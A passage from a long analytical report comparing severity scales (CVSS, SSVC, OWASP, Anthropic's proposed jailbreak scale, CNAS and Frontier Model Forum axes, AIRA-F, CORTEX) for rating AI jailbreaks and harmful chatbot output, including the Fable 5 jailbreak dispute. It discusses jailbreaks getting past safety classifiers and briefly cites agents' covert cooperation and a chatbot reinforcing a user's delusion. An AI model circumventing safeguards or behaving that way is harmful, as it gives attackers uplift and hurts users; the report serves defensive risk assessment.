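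The sudden braking might be severe for safety and negligible for privacy. Stealing a driver's location history might do major privacy damage but no physical harm. Engineers then combine the damage with the attack's feasibility to get a risk value, and the standard allows a separate value for each kind of damage. Ratings like the carmakers' would distinguish the unsafe guidance from the stolen records in Nagaraja and Bahsi's healthcare example, where CVSS scored them alike.

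All four ratings concern road users, such as drivers, passengers, pedestrians and vehicle owners. Financial damage therefore means a loss to the car's owner, not the maker's recall costs. Companies may add further categories. However, the standard covers damage that results when an attacker compromises a security property of some part of the vehicle, usually confidentiality, integrity or availability. If a car's voice assistant persuaded the driver to make a reckless manoeuvre without anyone having tampered with it, the harm would be as hard to rate as the chatbot's.

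The OWASP Risk Rating Methodology mostly covers harm to a business. OWASP, the Open Worldwide Application Security Project, is a non-profit that publishes free security guidance. The four technical impact factors in its method are confidentiality, integrity, availability and accountability, which means whether anyone can trace an action to a person. The four business factors are financial damage, reputational damage, non-compliance with rules, and privacy violation. Testers rate each factor from 0 to 9. For reputational damage, 1 means minimal damage and 9 means damage to the brand. The rating for privacy violation depends on how many people's personal information is exposed.

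This lets the bank with the embarrassing screenshot record its actual complaint, but averaging lowers the score. If a tester gives reputational damage the full 9 and the other three business factors 0, the business impact is 9 ÷ 4, or 2.25, which OWASP classes as low because it is below 3. With low impact, the overall severity can't exceed Medium, even if the attack is very likely. A bank that cares mainly about its reputation would have to change the weights, which OWASP allows.

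OWASP's standard factors do not include physical injury, but it suggests that users add the factors they need. For example, a military application might add loss of human life. The method also treats business impact as stemming from technical impact, so the screenshot fits the reputation scale better than it fits the reasoning behind it.

| System | Who suffers the harm | Who rates it | What must happen first |
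|---|---|---|---|
| CVSS 4.0 Safety | Anyone the exploit could predictably injure | Supplier sets the flag, customer changes the score | For the score, a loss of integrity or availability |
| SSVC Safety Impact | Operators, users and third parties | Supplier or customer, each for its own decisions | A vulnerability |
| ISO/SAE 21434 | Road users | Carmaker or parts supplier | Loss of a security property |
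| OWASP Risk Rating | The business, and people whose data it exposes | Security tester, with advice from the business | A technical impact |

### The US government's move from CVSS to SSVC

In June 2026, a new order from the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) changed how federal civilian agencies decide which flaws to repair first. Under an earlier binding order, *BOD 19-02*, agencies had 15 days to fix a flaw rated Critical on an internet-facing system and 30 days for one rated High, and CISA used CVSS for those ratings. Mascellino (2026), in *CISA Orders Agencies to Patch by Risk, Not Severity*, reported that the new order revokes *BOD 19-02* and that agencies no longer have to use CVSS to set priorities.

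CISA's *BOD 26-04* (2026) bases each deadline on four questions:

- Can outsiders reach the affected system over a public network?
- Is the flaw in CISA's catalogue of vulnerabilities that attackers are known to have exploited?
- Can an attacker automate every step of the attack?
- Does the attacker gain partial or total control?

Depending on the answers, the deadline ranges from three days to the system's next major upgrade. The worst cases get three days and also require a check for intruders. CERT/CC's *How to Use the CISA Response Timeline SSVC Decision Tree* lists all 16 combinations of answers. It is therefore fair to say SSVC has replaced CVSS for these deadlines, although only two of the four questions, those on automation and control, come from SSVC's standard set.

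Agencies must meet the new deadlines from December 7, 2026, according to *CISA Directive Highlights Risk-Based Vulnerability Management* (2026) by the law firm Wiley Rein. The order does not bind private companies, but FedRAMP (2026), the US government's approval programme for cloud services, is making related rules mandatory by the same date.

None of the four questions covers harm to people, but an earlier guide to SSVC did (CISA, 2022). Under that guide, analysts rated the effect on public well-being, including psychological and financial harm, as Minimal, Material or Irreversible, and combined that rating with how much essential work depended on the product.

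The difference matters for the factory robot. Suppose the robot is on a closed network and no essential work depends on it. Suppose also that someone has published a way to take total control of it, but attackers have not used the method and can't automate it. Under the 2022 guide, the flaw could wait for the normal update schedule if the robot could barely hurt anyone, but it needed a faster repair if the robot could kill several people. Under the 2026 order, the flaw can wait until the robot's next major upgrade in either case.

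Leaving out harm to people has a practical advantage. CISA publishes answers to three of the four questions for every flaw with a CVE identifier, so agencies only need to work out whether their own system is exposed. It could not easily publish an answer about injuries, because they depend on where the software runs. Sunil Gottumukkala, who heads a company that sells repair tools, told Mascellino that knowing a flaw is exploited is only half the job, and the other half is knowing whether it matters in the customer's own environment.

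SSVC's question about control covers jailbreaks without stretching the meaning of "integrity", because CERT/CC defines partial control as limited control over the software's behaviour or limited exposure of information about it. But partial is also the lowest answer available. If a jailbreak of a public chatbot had a CVE identifier, was not in the catalogue of exploited flaws and was easy to automate, the deadline would be 14 days, whether the chatbot wrote a slur or explained how to shut down a water plant.

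### An older idea than AI findings

Rating systems began adding an impact axis for harm outside the triad at least two decades ago. OWASP's business factors date from the 2000s. CERT/CC based the levels of its safety scale on hazard categories for aircraft software, and cites a US aviation safety handbook from 2000. CVSS had such an axis, called Collateral Damage Potential, from its first version in 2005 until version 3.0 dropped it in 2015. It covered loss of life, damage to property, and lost revenue or productivity.

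These precedents support adding scales for people, money and reputation, but they mostly cover harm that follows a technical problem. Proposals for AI findings go further when they include harm from a system that is working as built and that nobody has broken into.

CVSS 2, released in 2007, set a partial precedent, probably by accident, for scoring harm from a flaw that causes no loss of confidentiality, integrity or availability. Customers could raise a flaw's score for collateral damage by up to half the difference between that score and 10. If all of a customer's systems were at risk, a flaw that scored 6.0 could rise to 8.0, and a flaw with none of those losses could rise from 0 to 5.0.

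## How can help with dangerous tasks be rated?

The older scales describe damage caused by a flaw in the damaged system or in something connected to it. A chatbot that explains how to shut down a water treatment plant may have no connection to the plant, and nothing happens there unless the user acts on the explanation. An analyst can instead rate what people who study AI risk call uplift, the extra ability to cause harm that a person gains from a model, compared with the tools already available.

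### Uplift as a comparison

Measuring uplift means comparing what happens with and without the model. Imagine that 1,000 untrained people set out to shut down the plant. With search engines, public manuals and free hacking tools, one would succeed. If they also had the chatbot's explanation, 21 would, so the uplift is 20 people in 1,000. But if a clear guide to the same attack were already online, perhaps 20 people would succeed without the chatbot. The uplift would then be one in 1,000, even though the chatbot's reply would be identical.

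The result also depends on who is asking. A professional hacker might have succeeded anyway and would only save time, perhaps by finishing a week's work in an afternoon. The task matters too, since helping 20 more people deface a village website is much less serious than helping 20 more people cut off a town's water. An impact axis for uplift therefore has to reflect both how much the model adds and how much damage the task could do.

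CVSS analysts already make a small comparison of this kind, because they count only what an attacker gains from the exploit. That is fairly easy to check, since an analyst can look up which files an account could already open. Uplift is harder to judge, because the analyst has to know what else the attacker could have used, from any source, and how well it would have worked.

### The Fable 5 dispute

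In June 2026, the US government restricted access to Anthropic's AI model Claude Fable 5 over a jailbreak, while the government and Anthropic still disagreed about how serious the jailbreak was. Fable 5 is a restricted version of Mythos, which has strong hacking abilities. *Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026), a commentary from the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, describes the episode. Within days of the release, US officials heard that researchers at Amazon and several other companies had jailbroken Fable 5 and apparently obtained information useful for cyberattacks. Anthropic did not immediately fix the jailbreak and withdraw the model. The Commerce Department then barred all foreign nationals, inside or outside the United States, from using it. The US government had never before used export controls to restrict an AI model.

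The controls took effect on June 12 and also covered Mythos 5, according to Resilient Cyber's *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?*, an article by a security practitioner. Anthropic could not reliably check users' nationality in real time, so it suspended access for everyone.

Anthropic and the administration emphasized different things about the jailbreak. According to CNAS, Anthropic called it "a potential narrow, non-universal jailbreak" and said that the evidence for it was only verbal. The administration stressed that the report came from a "highly credible trusted partner". Anthropic's description concerned how many tasks the technique worked on, while the administration's concerned how far to trust the source. Neither description covered how much more an attacker could now do.

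According to Resilient Cyber, Anthropic later found in tests that several less capable models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, the Chinese model Kimi K2.7 and Anthropic's own Claude Haiku 4.5, could reproduce the same demonstrations of finding and exploiting vulnerabilities. If that is right, the uplift was small, because an attacker could have got the same help elsewhere. However, Anthropic had a strong interest in this result, and such tests depend heavily on how they are set up. For example, a weaker model that finds a flaw after getting a hint about its location has not matched one that finds it unaided.

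The controls ended on June 30, when Anthropic announced Fable 5's return. Poireault (2026) reported in *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails* that a new safety classifier, a separate AI system that screens conversations for dangerous requests, blocked the technique in over 99% of cases. Resilient Cyber adds that the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a government body that tests AI models, verified this. It was still unclear how serious the jailbreak had been.

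Smaller disagreements of this kind are common. *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It* (Gleave) draws on experience at FAR.AI, a non-profit that tests models for many developers before release. Gleave writes that developers listen to reports but dispute their severity and decide alone when to update their safeguards.

### The four axes of CJS

Anthropic responded to the dispute by proposing a scale for rating the severity of jailbreaks. Quartz reported that Anthropic was working on an industry-wide rubric with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners in Glasswing, its cybersecurity programme. A fuller draft was public by July 3, according to Mitchell's *Anthropic widens Fable 5 safeguards & rates jailbreaks* (2026). Anthropic hopes that developers and governments can use the scale, called Cyber Jailbreak Severity (CJS), to discuss jailbreak risk in consistent terms.

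An assessor scores each jailbreak on four axes.

| Axis | What the assessor judges | Low score | High score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | How far the technique takes an attacker beyond existing tools | Existing tools do the same | Expert-level output, or a large speed-up for experts, with severe consequences if misused |
| Breadth of capability gain | How many targets, tasks or types of attack it works on | A single vulnerability | Many different targets and types of attack |
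| Ease of weaponisation | How much effort and skill it takes to turn the technique into a working attack | Skilled prompting and many retries | Success on the first or second try |
| Discoverability | How easily an attacker can obtain the technique | Months of specialist work, or a trusted reporter who keeps it secret | Already public, or so easy to find that it might as well be |

The capability gain axis concerns skill at hacking, while the ease of weaponisation axis concerns skill at using language models. If a jailbreak took great patience to operate but produced something that a professional hacker could not have made, it would score high on capability gain and low on ease of weaponisation.

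The reliability of the output also affects capability gain. Suppose a jailbroken model lists 50 possible flaws in a program and only two are real. An expert could test all 50, but a novice could not tell which to pursue. Anthropic lowers the score in such cases because the attacker still has to judge which flaws are likely to be real.

Anthropic's rules on what Fable 5 may do use the same comparison. The company classes finding vulnerabilities that other widely available models cannot find as high-risk, and its classifiers should block the model from doing so. If other models or tools can already find a vulnerability, the company considers finding it low-risk and is generally willing to allow it, since defenders need to find flaws to fix them.

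The classifiers also block many harmless requests, because Anthropic prefers some false alarms to missing a dangerous request. It calls these harmless but blocked requests the safety margin. Someone who gets past a classifier and obtains only ordinary debugging help has gained nothing dangerous. Under CVSS, this bypass could count as a complete loss of protection on the broad reading of integrity and score 7.5, whereas it should score zero under CJS.

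### From four scores to one level

The assessor adds up the four scores, and the total determines a level: CJS-0 (None, or Informational), CJS-1 (Low), CJS-2 (Medium), CJS-3 (High) or CJS-4 (Critical). Anthropic intends each level to be several times more serious than the one below. Adding the scores makes some sense on such a scale, because if each extra point multiplies the danger, adding scores is equivalent to multiplying the dangers they represent.

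One of the two exceptions to the sum applies when capability gain is zero. Scoring then stops and the finding is rated CJS-0. A jailbreak that is public, effortless and effective on every kind of target still gets this lowest level if its output gives attackers nothing new. The CVSS base score is also 0 when there is no impact, but under CJS "no impact" means no new ability for an attacker.

The other exception lets assessors use judgement to raise the level, but never to lower it. Anthropic gives several possible reasons for raising it. A single output, such as a new critical vulnerability in widely used software, may be serious enough to require a response. The developer may be unable to fix the problem soon. The jailbreak may also be more harmful when combined with other known findings. The draft does not specify whether an assessor can also raise a finding that has stopped at zero, which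 would matter for a technique that is useless alone but completes such a combination.

In the water plant example, assume that the user needed a jailbreak to get the instructions, that no public tool offers the same help, and that the technique works for only one vulnerability in the plant's control software. Capability gain is at or near its maximum of 4, since an untrained person got expert-level output that could cause severe harm. Breadth is 0. Ease is high if one prompt was enough. Discoverability is also 0 if the finder tells only the developer. If the total seems too low for a threat to a town's water, the assessor can raise the level because of what this one output makes possible.

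CJS doesn't cover the other four test cases (the hateful leaflet, the delusion, the embarrassing screenshot and the deleted contracts) because none of them is help with a cyberattack. Anthropic also excludes ordinary fraud and scams from the scope of its cybersecurity classifiers, even though a model could give a swindler considerable uplift.

### Log4Shell before and after the scanners

Anthropic illustrates the moving comparison with Log4Shell, a real flaw in widely used logging software. The flaw became public in December 2021. In each of three hypothetical cases, someone jailbreaks a model and gets it to identify the flaw. Two of the cases are set in December 2021, when Anthropic assumes no other tool or model could find Log4Shell. In those two cases, the jailbreak gives an attacker something new, so the assessor then scores the other axes.

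The third case takes place today, when the flaw is well known and every scanner detects it. Capability gain is now zero, so scoring stops and the level falls to CJS-0. The model does the same thing in all three cases, and Anthropic says the level changes "because the baseline moved".

Log4Shell is still as severe as before, with a CVSS score of 10.0, and an attacker who comes across an unpatched server can still take it over. CVSS rates the flaw in the server, while CJS rates how much the jailbreak improves an attacker's chances of finding it. The jailbreak adds nothing once a free scanner can find the flaw just as well.

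A CJS rating needs a date because capability gain tends to fall as other tools improve, while discoverability tends to rise as more people learn of a technique. A jailbreak could start with a middling rating, rise when somebody publishes it, and drop to zero when a public tool can give the same help.

The example is easy to score because every scanner now finds Log4Shell. A jailbreak would be harder to score if the only other tool with the same ability were expensive, or available only to vetted companies. Anthropic compares the output with tools and information attackers can already access, so a rival model that ordinary attackers cannot use should not lower the score. An assessor would still have to decide how many attackers could afford the expensive tool.

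### Universality, depth, unlocks and diffusion

CNAS proposed four axes of its own on June 26, while Fable 5 was still offline. The axes are meant for US government assessments of jailbreaks and are not limited to cyberattacks.

- Universality: whether the jailbreak works for a single prompt, for many prompts in one field, or across several fields.
- Depth: whether it works for a single exchange, for a longer conversation, or for an agent carrying out a long task.
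- Unlocks: how dangerous the resulting content is, from minor or already available help to severe harms that would otherwise be out of reach.
- Diffusion: how many people can obtain or reproduce the jailbreak, from one sophisticated team to anyone who can copy a published prompt.

Universality and unlocks correspond roughly to breadth and capability gain in CJS. Diffusion covers discoverability and part of ease of weaponisation. Depth has no counterpart in CJS. It is a useful addition because an attacker may need an agent that works for hours, and a jailbreak that gets one answer from a model may fail over that time. CNAS cites a case from Fable 5's documentation in which the UK's AI Security Institute, a government testing body, developed a jailbreak for single exchanges within hours but took days to extend it to longer agentic work.

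The unlocks axis combines how bad the harm is with whether the attacker could have caused it anyway. Help belongs at the bottom if the harm is trivial or if anyone can already look up the same information. Only new help with a grave harm reaches the top. The highest score for capability gain in CJS works in much the same way. This handles the extremes well, but assessors could reasonably disagree on cases in between, such as whether a large step towards a moderate harm should outrank a small step towards a catastrophe.

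Officials could use the four CNAS axes to organise an assessment. CNAS does not assign points to the axes or combine them into a level, so two teams that agreed on all four descriptions might still disagree on whether the jailbreak justified taking a model offline.

### The Frontier Model Forum's framework

The most recent proposal comes from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry-supported non-profit. *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains* (Ferreira, 2026) reported on November 10 that the Forum had proposed a "CVSS-style" system for grading jailbreaks by their capability gains, scope and how easy they are to deploy. The Forum's six members are Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, according to its executive director's June testimony to a congressional subcommittee (Meserole, 2026).

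| What the axis covers | CJS | CNAS | Frontier Model Forum |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the attacker gains | Capability gain | Unlocks | Capability gains |
| How many tasks the jailbreak works on | Breadth of capability gain | Universality | Scope |
| How much effort it takes to use | Ease of weaponisation | Partly diffusion | Ease of deployment |
| Who can obtain it | Discoverability | Diffusion | No separate axis reported |
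| How long an interaction it survives | No separate axis | Depth | No separate axis reported |

The Forum's three headings closely match the first three axes of CJS. Anthropic, Amazon, Google and Microsoft, all Forum members, had already been drafting a scale together, so the Forum's framework probably continues that work. If so, OpenAI and Meta also support the idea to some extent, at least as members of the Forum.

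The three headings don't include discoverability, which could matter. If the Forum has dropped it, a jailbreak's grade no longer rises just because more people have heard of it, but if the Forum counts it under ease of deployment, publicity may still affect the grade.

Members of the Frontier Model Forum could also use a common scale when they exchange information about vulnerabilities, which may include jailbreaks. They share this information under a March 2025 agreement, described in the Forum's *FMF Information-Sharing*. A grade on that scale would help a company that receives a report decide how quickly to test its own models.

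### Impact and likelihood in one total

Capability gain is an impact axis because it describes what an attacker can do after the jailbreak succeeds. Breadth is mostly an impact axis too, since a technique that works on many targets can do more damage. But Anthropic points out that a broad technique is more likely to cover every step of a multi-step attack, so breadth also affects the chance of success.

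The other two axes describe how quickly a jailbreak could become a real-world problem. Ease of weaponisation resembles the ease-of-attack ratings in the CVSS base score. Discoverability is closer to likelihood, because it depends on what other people know rather than on what the jailbreak does.

Despite its name, CJS measures something between severity and risk, because a jailbreak with one point less for capability gain and one point more for discoverability gets the same total. That may suit a developer deciding what to fix first, since a public jailbreak is more urgent than a secret one, but it is less useful to government officials who want to know the worst that could happen. Publishing the four scores beside the level, like a CVSS vector string, would serve both.

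Giving a confidential jailbreak a discoverability score of zero is also questionable, because somebody else could still find the same technique. CNAS notes that the UK institute found a universal jailbreak for GPT-5.5 within six hours of testing. If its staff had told only OpenAI, the draft's wording would allow a score of zero, even though another skilled team might have found the jailbreak in an afternoon. The time it took to find a jailbreak would be a better guide to discoverability than whether the finders kept it confidential.

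Resilient Cyber raises a different objection, that CJS leaves out where the model runs. A jailbroken customer service chatbot poses a very different risk from a jailbroken agent that controls a company's production systems, even if the same technique worked on both. The author expects most organisations to skip the work of adjusting a general score to their own circumstances, as they did with CVSS.

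This objection is strong for agents but weaker for uplift. If a user wants instructions for attacking a water plant, it makes little difference whether they come from a shop's chatbot or a bank's, as long as the same model produces the same text. The plant's operator bears the harm in either case. A general score for uplift can therefore apply across more deployments than one for a flaw that damages the system containing it.

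### Who sets the baseline

Under the rule that capability gain stops the scoring, the result depends heavily on who decides what attackers could already do. An assessor cannot lower a CJS level after calculating it, but can lower capability gain beforehand by choosing a broad list of existing tools. If Anthropic had scored the Fable 5 jailbreak itself, its finding that weaker models could do the same would probably have led to a CJS-0 or close to it. A government tester who thought the comparison unfair could have reached a much higher level under the same rules.

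Developers face the same difficulty when they decide whether a new model is too dangerous to release without extra safeguards. The Frontier Model Forum's *Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds for Frontier AI Frameworks* (2025) calls the choice between fixed and moving baselines an open question. A fixed baseline is consistent, but it can hold back a careful developer while competitors with weaker safeguards carry on. A moving baseline reflects what is currently available, but it allows "risk creep", in which danger grows gradually without anyone recording a large step.

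To illustrate risk creep, suppose each new model lets untrained attackers succeed in five more of every 100 attempts than the best earlier model did. An assessor who compares each model with the best earlier one records an uplift of five every time, even though by the tenth model attackers succeed in 50 more of every 100 attempts than they did originally. Keeping the original baseline would capture the full increase.

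The Log4Shell example depends on the moving baseline, because that jailbreak would always be rated severe against a baseline fixed in November 2021. The moving baseline is right for deciding whether to block a particular technique, since blocking help that is available everywhere protects nobody. Judging whether the world has become more dangerous requires a fixed baseline, so an assessor could report ratings against both.

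Because the baseline moves, a jailbreak that works on many models could get a lower rating under CJS if developers compare their models with one another's. An older scale, in *Jailbreak Evaluation* from the AI bug bounty programme 0DIN, instead treats a jailbreak as more severe if it works on models from several vendors. Suppose one technique makes ten equally capable models help with an attack. Each developer could argue that attackers can get the same help from the other nine, so all ten could report no capability gain. A sensible assessor would compare the jailbreak with what attackers had before anyone found it, but the rules would need to require this.

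A developer can also move the baseline by releasing its own models. The models that Resilient Cyber lists in the Fable 5 comparison include two of Anthropic's, Claude Opus 4.8 and Claude Haiku 4.5. Leaving them out would be artificial because attackers could use them, but counting them means each release makes later jailbreaks look less serious.

Good tests would narrow these disagreements, but Axios' *AI's hacking skills are outgrowing existing tests* (2026) reported in July that the leading models were outgrowing existing measures of their hacking abilities. The Frontier Model Forum's *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026) describes thresholds for advanced cyber risks as hard to set and evaluate.

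US agencies had until August 1 to set up a classified process for benchmarking frontier models, according to Axios. In August, *OpenAI Agents' Covert Cooperation Before Cyberattacks* (Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks, 2026) reported that the White House had announced its framework for evaluating frontier capabilities but was not releasing it publicly. Secrecy may be justified for tests that describe dangerous attacks in detail, but it prevents an outside researcher who reports a jailbreak from checking the rating against the government's baseline.

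### From cyberattacks to biology

CJS covers only cyberattacks, and some of its rules would be risky to use for rating help with biological weapons. Its breadth axis scores a technique zero if it works on only one vulnerability. A jailbreak that yields usable help with one dangerous pathogen would be just as narrow, but one pathogen could be enough to cause a catastrophe. An assessor could use judgement to raise the level, but the scale is a poor fit for biological weapons if the most serious cases need an exception.

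The emphasis on experts also causes problems. To score capability gain, Anthropic asks whether the output is useful to experts "and not only novices". That is reasonable where skilled attackers are plentiful and novices can already download powerful tools. In biology, a model that raised many more people to the level of a trained specialist could be very dangerous even if it taught specialists nothing. The top score allows for expert-level output, so an assessor using CJS could recognise this harm, but might miss it by concentrating on the question about experts.

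Anthropic argues that in cybersecurity, defenders gain more from learning about a vulnerability than attackers do, because defenders can fix it. This supports a low rating for flaws that many models can find. Widespread knowledge of a biological threat is less reassuring, because a vaccine or treatment usually takes far longer to develop than a software patch.

Testers can check a cyber baseline by running a scanner on deliberately vulnerable software, but they cannot safely or ethically test biological uplift by letting people attempt a real attack. They have to use substitutes, such as knowledge questions or harmless laboratory tasks, and then estimate how well the results apply to real attacks. Any score for biological capability gain would therefore be less certain than one for cyber.

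The Frontier Model Forum has so far covered biological and cyber risks partly in separate documents. Its *Publications* page lists 2025 briefs on biosafety thresholds and on reporting tiers for biological safety evaluations, and a 2026 report on cyber risks. CNAS's axes would transfer more easily than those of CJS, because the universality axis covers several fields and the unlocks axis does not depend on whether experts benefit. But an assessor would still need a separate baseline for each field.

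A government scale could start from the hazard itself. *A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* (2026) proposes that US agencies and national laboratories set hazard levels for AI covering weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and loss of control. It models them on the categories for nuclear facilities and the biosafety levels for laboratories. A dangerous virus keeps its biosafety level even if more laboratories hold samples of it. The proposed levels would determine which safeguards a model needs and would not rate individual jailbreaks, but a jailbreak scale could apply the same principle by setting a minimum level for help with the worst harms, however small the measured uplift.

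### Who should own the scale

Developers have good reasons to write the first draft. They know how their safeguards work, they can test a technique on models that outsiders cannot access, and they see attempts at misuse. Software vendors already rate their own products under CVSS, but they do not own the standard, and anyone can recalculate the scores from the published ratings.

Resilient Cyber argues that a scale will lack credibility if the companies whose models it rates maintain it, and that separate scales for each developer and regulator would be even worse. The author would prefer that an industry body such as OWASP maintain the scale, and considers AIVSS, OWASP's draft scoring system for AI, the most natural place for it. The author is a founding member of AIVSS and so has an interest in this choice, but the concern about credibility does not depend on it.

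The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* reported that the three companies were planning a standards body for AI safety without government oversight, and hoped to launch it by the end of 2026 or early in 2027. Such a body could prevent each company from inventing its own scale, but it would do little to reassure a researcher who thinks that all three underrate jailbreaks.

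CNAS would have CAISI and the National Security Agency collect reports, reproduce each jailbreak, test it on models from different developers and judge its severity. This would check companies' claims about what rival models can do, the main point in dispute over Fable 5. But the government also has an interest in the rating because it can take a model offline, and in June it acted while the jailbreak's severity was still in dispute.

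Dividing the work would be safer. An independent body could control the definitions, developers could propose scores, and government testers could measure the baseline and publish as much of it as security allows. The scores for capability gain would matter most, because a zero there ends the assessment. A developer that claims a zero should therefore have to name the public tools that do the same job and let someone else try them.

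## How can harmful content, manipulation and reputational damage be rated?

CJS leaves out the hateful leaflet, the user with the delusion and the bank's embarrassing screenshot. In all three cases the words themselves do the harm, but the victims differ. The leaflet hurts members of a religious minority who may never have used the chatbot, the delusion case hurts the user, and the screenshot hurts the bank, which is the provider. "Provider" here means the company that offers the chatbot to the public, whether or not it built the model.

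### Three victims and four things to record

A rating needs to record what kind of injury the victims suffer, how many people are exposed, how vulnerable they are, and whether anyone can undo the harm.

| | User (the delusion) | Third parties (the leaflet) | Provider (the screenshot) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kind of injury | Psychological, and physical if an illness goes untreated | Fear, discrimination, possibly violence | Lost trust, perhaps lost customers |
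| Number exposed | This user, and anyone who brings a similar belief to the chatbot | The leaflet's readers and the minority it vilifies | The newspaper's readers |
| Vulnerability | High, because the user is already unwell | Higher if the minority already faces hostility | Higher if the business depends on trust |
| Reversibility | Treatment may help, but a death is final | Nobody can recall copies already handed out | An apology and time may repair it |

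How much a reply harms a user can depend more on the user's vulnerability than on the wording. Most people would ignore a chatbot's advice to stop seeing their doctor, but someone with psychosis might follow it. A tester can't know who will read a reply, so it makes sense to rate it for the people who use the product. The same sentence would then get different ratings in a companion app for teenagers and a tool for tax lawyers.

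The number of people exposed depends on what triggers the behaviour. If a chatbot insults people unprompted, every user is exposed, but if it does so only in response to an elaborate prompt, the insult reaches just the person who sought it.

Harmful text usually hurts third parties only after the user passes it on, so it can be rated like uplift, by comparing what the user can do with and without the chatbot. People have always been able to write hateful leaflets, so a rule like the one in CJS, which stops the scoring when attackers gain nothing new, would probably give a leaflet the lowest level. But the chatbot mostly adds speed and volume. Someone who could write one leaflet in an evening can now produce a hundred versions, each aimed at a different street, and a rating based on a single leaflet would miss this.

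### MITRE's category for harm outside the system

Security teams already have a label for such harms, *External Harms*. It comes from ATLAS, a public catalogue that the US non-profit MITRE maintains of techniques adversaries use against AI systems. The label covers adversaries who abuse their access to a system to cause harm outside it, whether to the organisation, its users or the general public.

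The category has several subtypes:

- Financial harm is the loss of money or property through theft, fraud, forgery or pressure to pay the adversary, according to the definition reproduced in PromptRiskDB's *Financial Harm*.
- Reputational harm is a loss of public trust in organisations. MITRE's *Reputational Harm* gives scandals and false impersonations as examples.
- Societal harm reaches the general public or a vulnerable group. The example in MITRE's *Societal Harm* is children being exposed to vulgar content.
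- User harm covers several kinds of harm to individual victims. MITRE's *User Harm* includes financial and reputational harm among them.

Two of these subtypes describe a kind of damage and two describe who is harmed, so they overlap. If a fraudster uses a chatbot to persuade a pensioner to hand over her savings, an analyst could file the case under financial harm, user harm or both.

The category also assumes an adversary. The leaflet fits if its author counts as one, and the screenshot fits because the visitor set out to get a damaging reply. The delusion doesn't fit, because the user was not attacking anybody. A broader scheme, *The Mechanisms of AI Harm* from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), lists six ways AI causes harm. Three are unintentional: failures of the AI, failures of human oversight, and harm that arises when an organisation integrates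 AI into its work.

However, the ATLAS definition of societal harm doesn't distinguish levels of severity. It covers both a single vulgar joke shown to a child and a leaflet campaign that drives families out of a town. Ranking these harms requires defining levels.

### AIRA-F and its seven dimensions

AIRA-F is a draft scale that puts harm to people first. An assessor gives a finding a level from 1 to 4 on each of seven dimensions. The scale's author, who has a medical background and no security training, accidentally found a failed safety filter and reported it to the vendor. After weeks without a reply, the author looked for a more professional way to write such reports, found that CVSS did not capture the harm, and drafted AIRA-F as an alternative.

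| Dimension | Weight | Level 1 | Level 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Physical safety | 2 | No physical risk | Risk of death or permanent disability |
| Mental health | 2 | No effect, or a good one | Psychosis, addiction or loss of contact with reality |
| Vulnerable people | 2 | No added risk | Severe harm aimed at the most vulnerable |
| Accidental triggering | 1.5 | Needs sophisticated manipulation | Happens in basic use |
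| Law and compliance | 1 | No legal implications | Criminal liability, sanctions or class actions |
| Safeguards | 1 | Several strong safeguards | None that work |
| Society | 1 | Affects individual users only | Threatens democratic institutions or social cohesion |

The assessor multiplies each level by its weight and adds up the results. For the delusion case, reasonable levels might be 3 for physical safety, 4 for mental health, 3 for vulnerable people, 3 for accidental triggering, 2 for law, 3 for safeguards and 1 for society. The total is 30.5, which would make the case one of the most serious findings on the scale, although it scored 0 on a strict reading of CVSS.

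But 30.5 is above the draft's stated maximum of 30. With these weights, the true maximum is 42. The minimum is 10.5, because every dimension starts at 1, so no finding can be rated as no risk (0) or low risk (1 to 8). A correct weather forecast, one of the draft's examples of a harmless reply, would score 10.5. That puts it in the medium band, which calls for stronger safety measures and a review within 30 to 90 days. The embarrassing screenshot would score about 14 and fall in the same band.

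Starting the levels at 0 would mostly fix the arithmetic. A more serious problem is that adding up the dimensions dilutes a grave harm of one kind. Suppose an expert jailbreak gets a model to give instructions that could kill someone, and every other dimension is at its lowest level. The total is 16.5, which falls between the medium band (ending at 16) and the high band (starting at 17). CERT/CC's safety scale avoids this dilution by using only the worst level.

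It is also doubtful that AIRA-F should add points for a vulnerable audience, because vulnerability is not itself an injury. It would make more sense for vulnerability to raise the rating of an injury. A frightening story is worse for a small child than for an adult, but a dull story harms neither, so a young audience should not raise its rating.

Two of the dimensions, accidental triggering and safeguards, measure how easily the harm occurs, not how severe it is. Accidental triggering is still worth recording because it distinguishes a user who worked to get a harmful reply from one who was only asking for help. AIRA-F is a draft for discussion with no reported trials, so it is unknown whether two assessors would choose the same levels.

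### CORTEX and its narrow range of scores

CORTEX (Composite Overlay for Risk Tiering and Exposure) is much more elaborate. Muhammad, Yow and colleagues (2025), in *CORTEX*, started from more than 1,200 reports in the AI Incident Database, a public catalogue of AI failures, and sorted them into 29 groups, although the counts they print for the groups add up to only 624. Each group gets a likelihood from 0 to 5, based on how often such incidents appear in the database, and an impact of up to 5. The calculation then has two steps:

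base risk = 1 − e^(−3 × likelihood × impact ÷ 25)

score = 0.35 × base risk + 0.15 × context + 0.15 × governance + 0.10 × technical exposure + 0.10 × environmental exposure + 0.15 × residual risk

The last five terms run from 0 to 1 and describe the deployment. Context is higher for products that children or patients use, for instance, and residual risk is higher if safeguards are weak. The authors' default settings for a general-purpose public chatbot produce scores like these:

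| Group of failures | Likelihood | Impact | Score | Tier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Discriminatory outcomes | 5 | 5 | 0.770 | High |
| Toxic output and misinformation | 5 | 4 | 0.756 | High |
| Leaks of personal data | 4 | 5 | 0.756 | High |
| Over-reliance on false answers | 3 | 4 | 0.705 | High |
| Chatbot radicalisation | 2 | 4 | 0.653 | Moderate |
| Feedback loops | 0 | 4 | 0.438 | Low |

The deployment settings alone contribute 0.4375, so even a trivial failure of such a chatbot scores at least that much. The maximum score is 0.770, below the 0.85 needed for the Critical tier. With the defaults for a diagnostic assistant in healthcare, the minimum score rises to 0.5625, and even a failure that never happens is rated Moderate.

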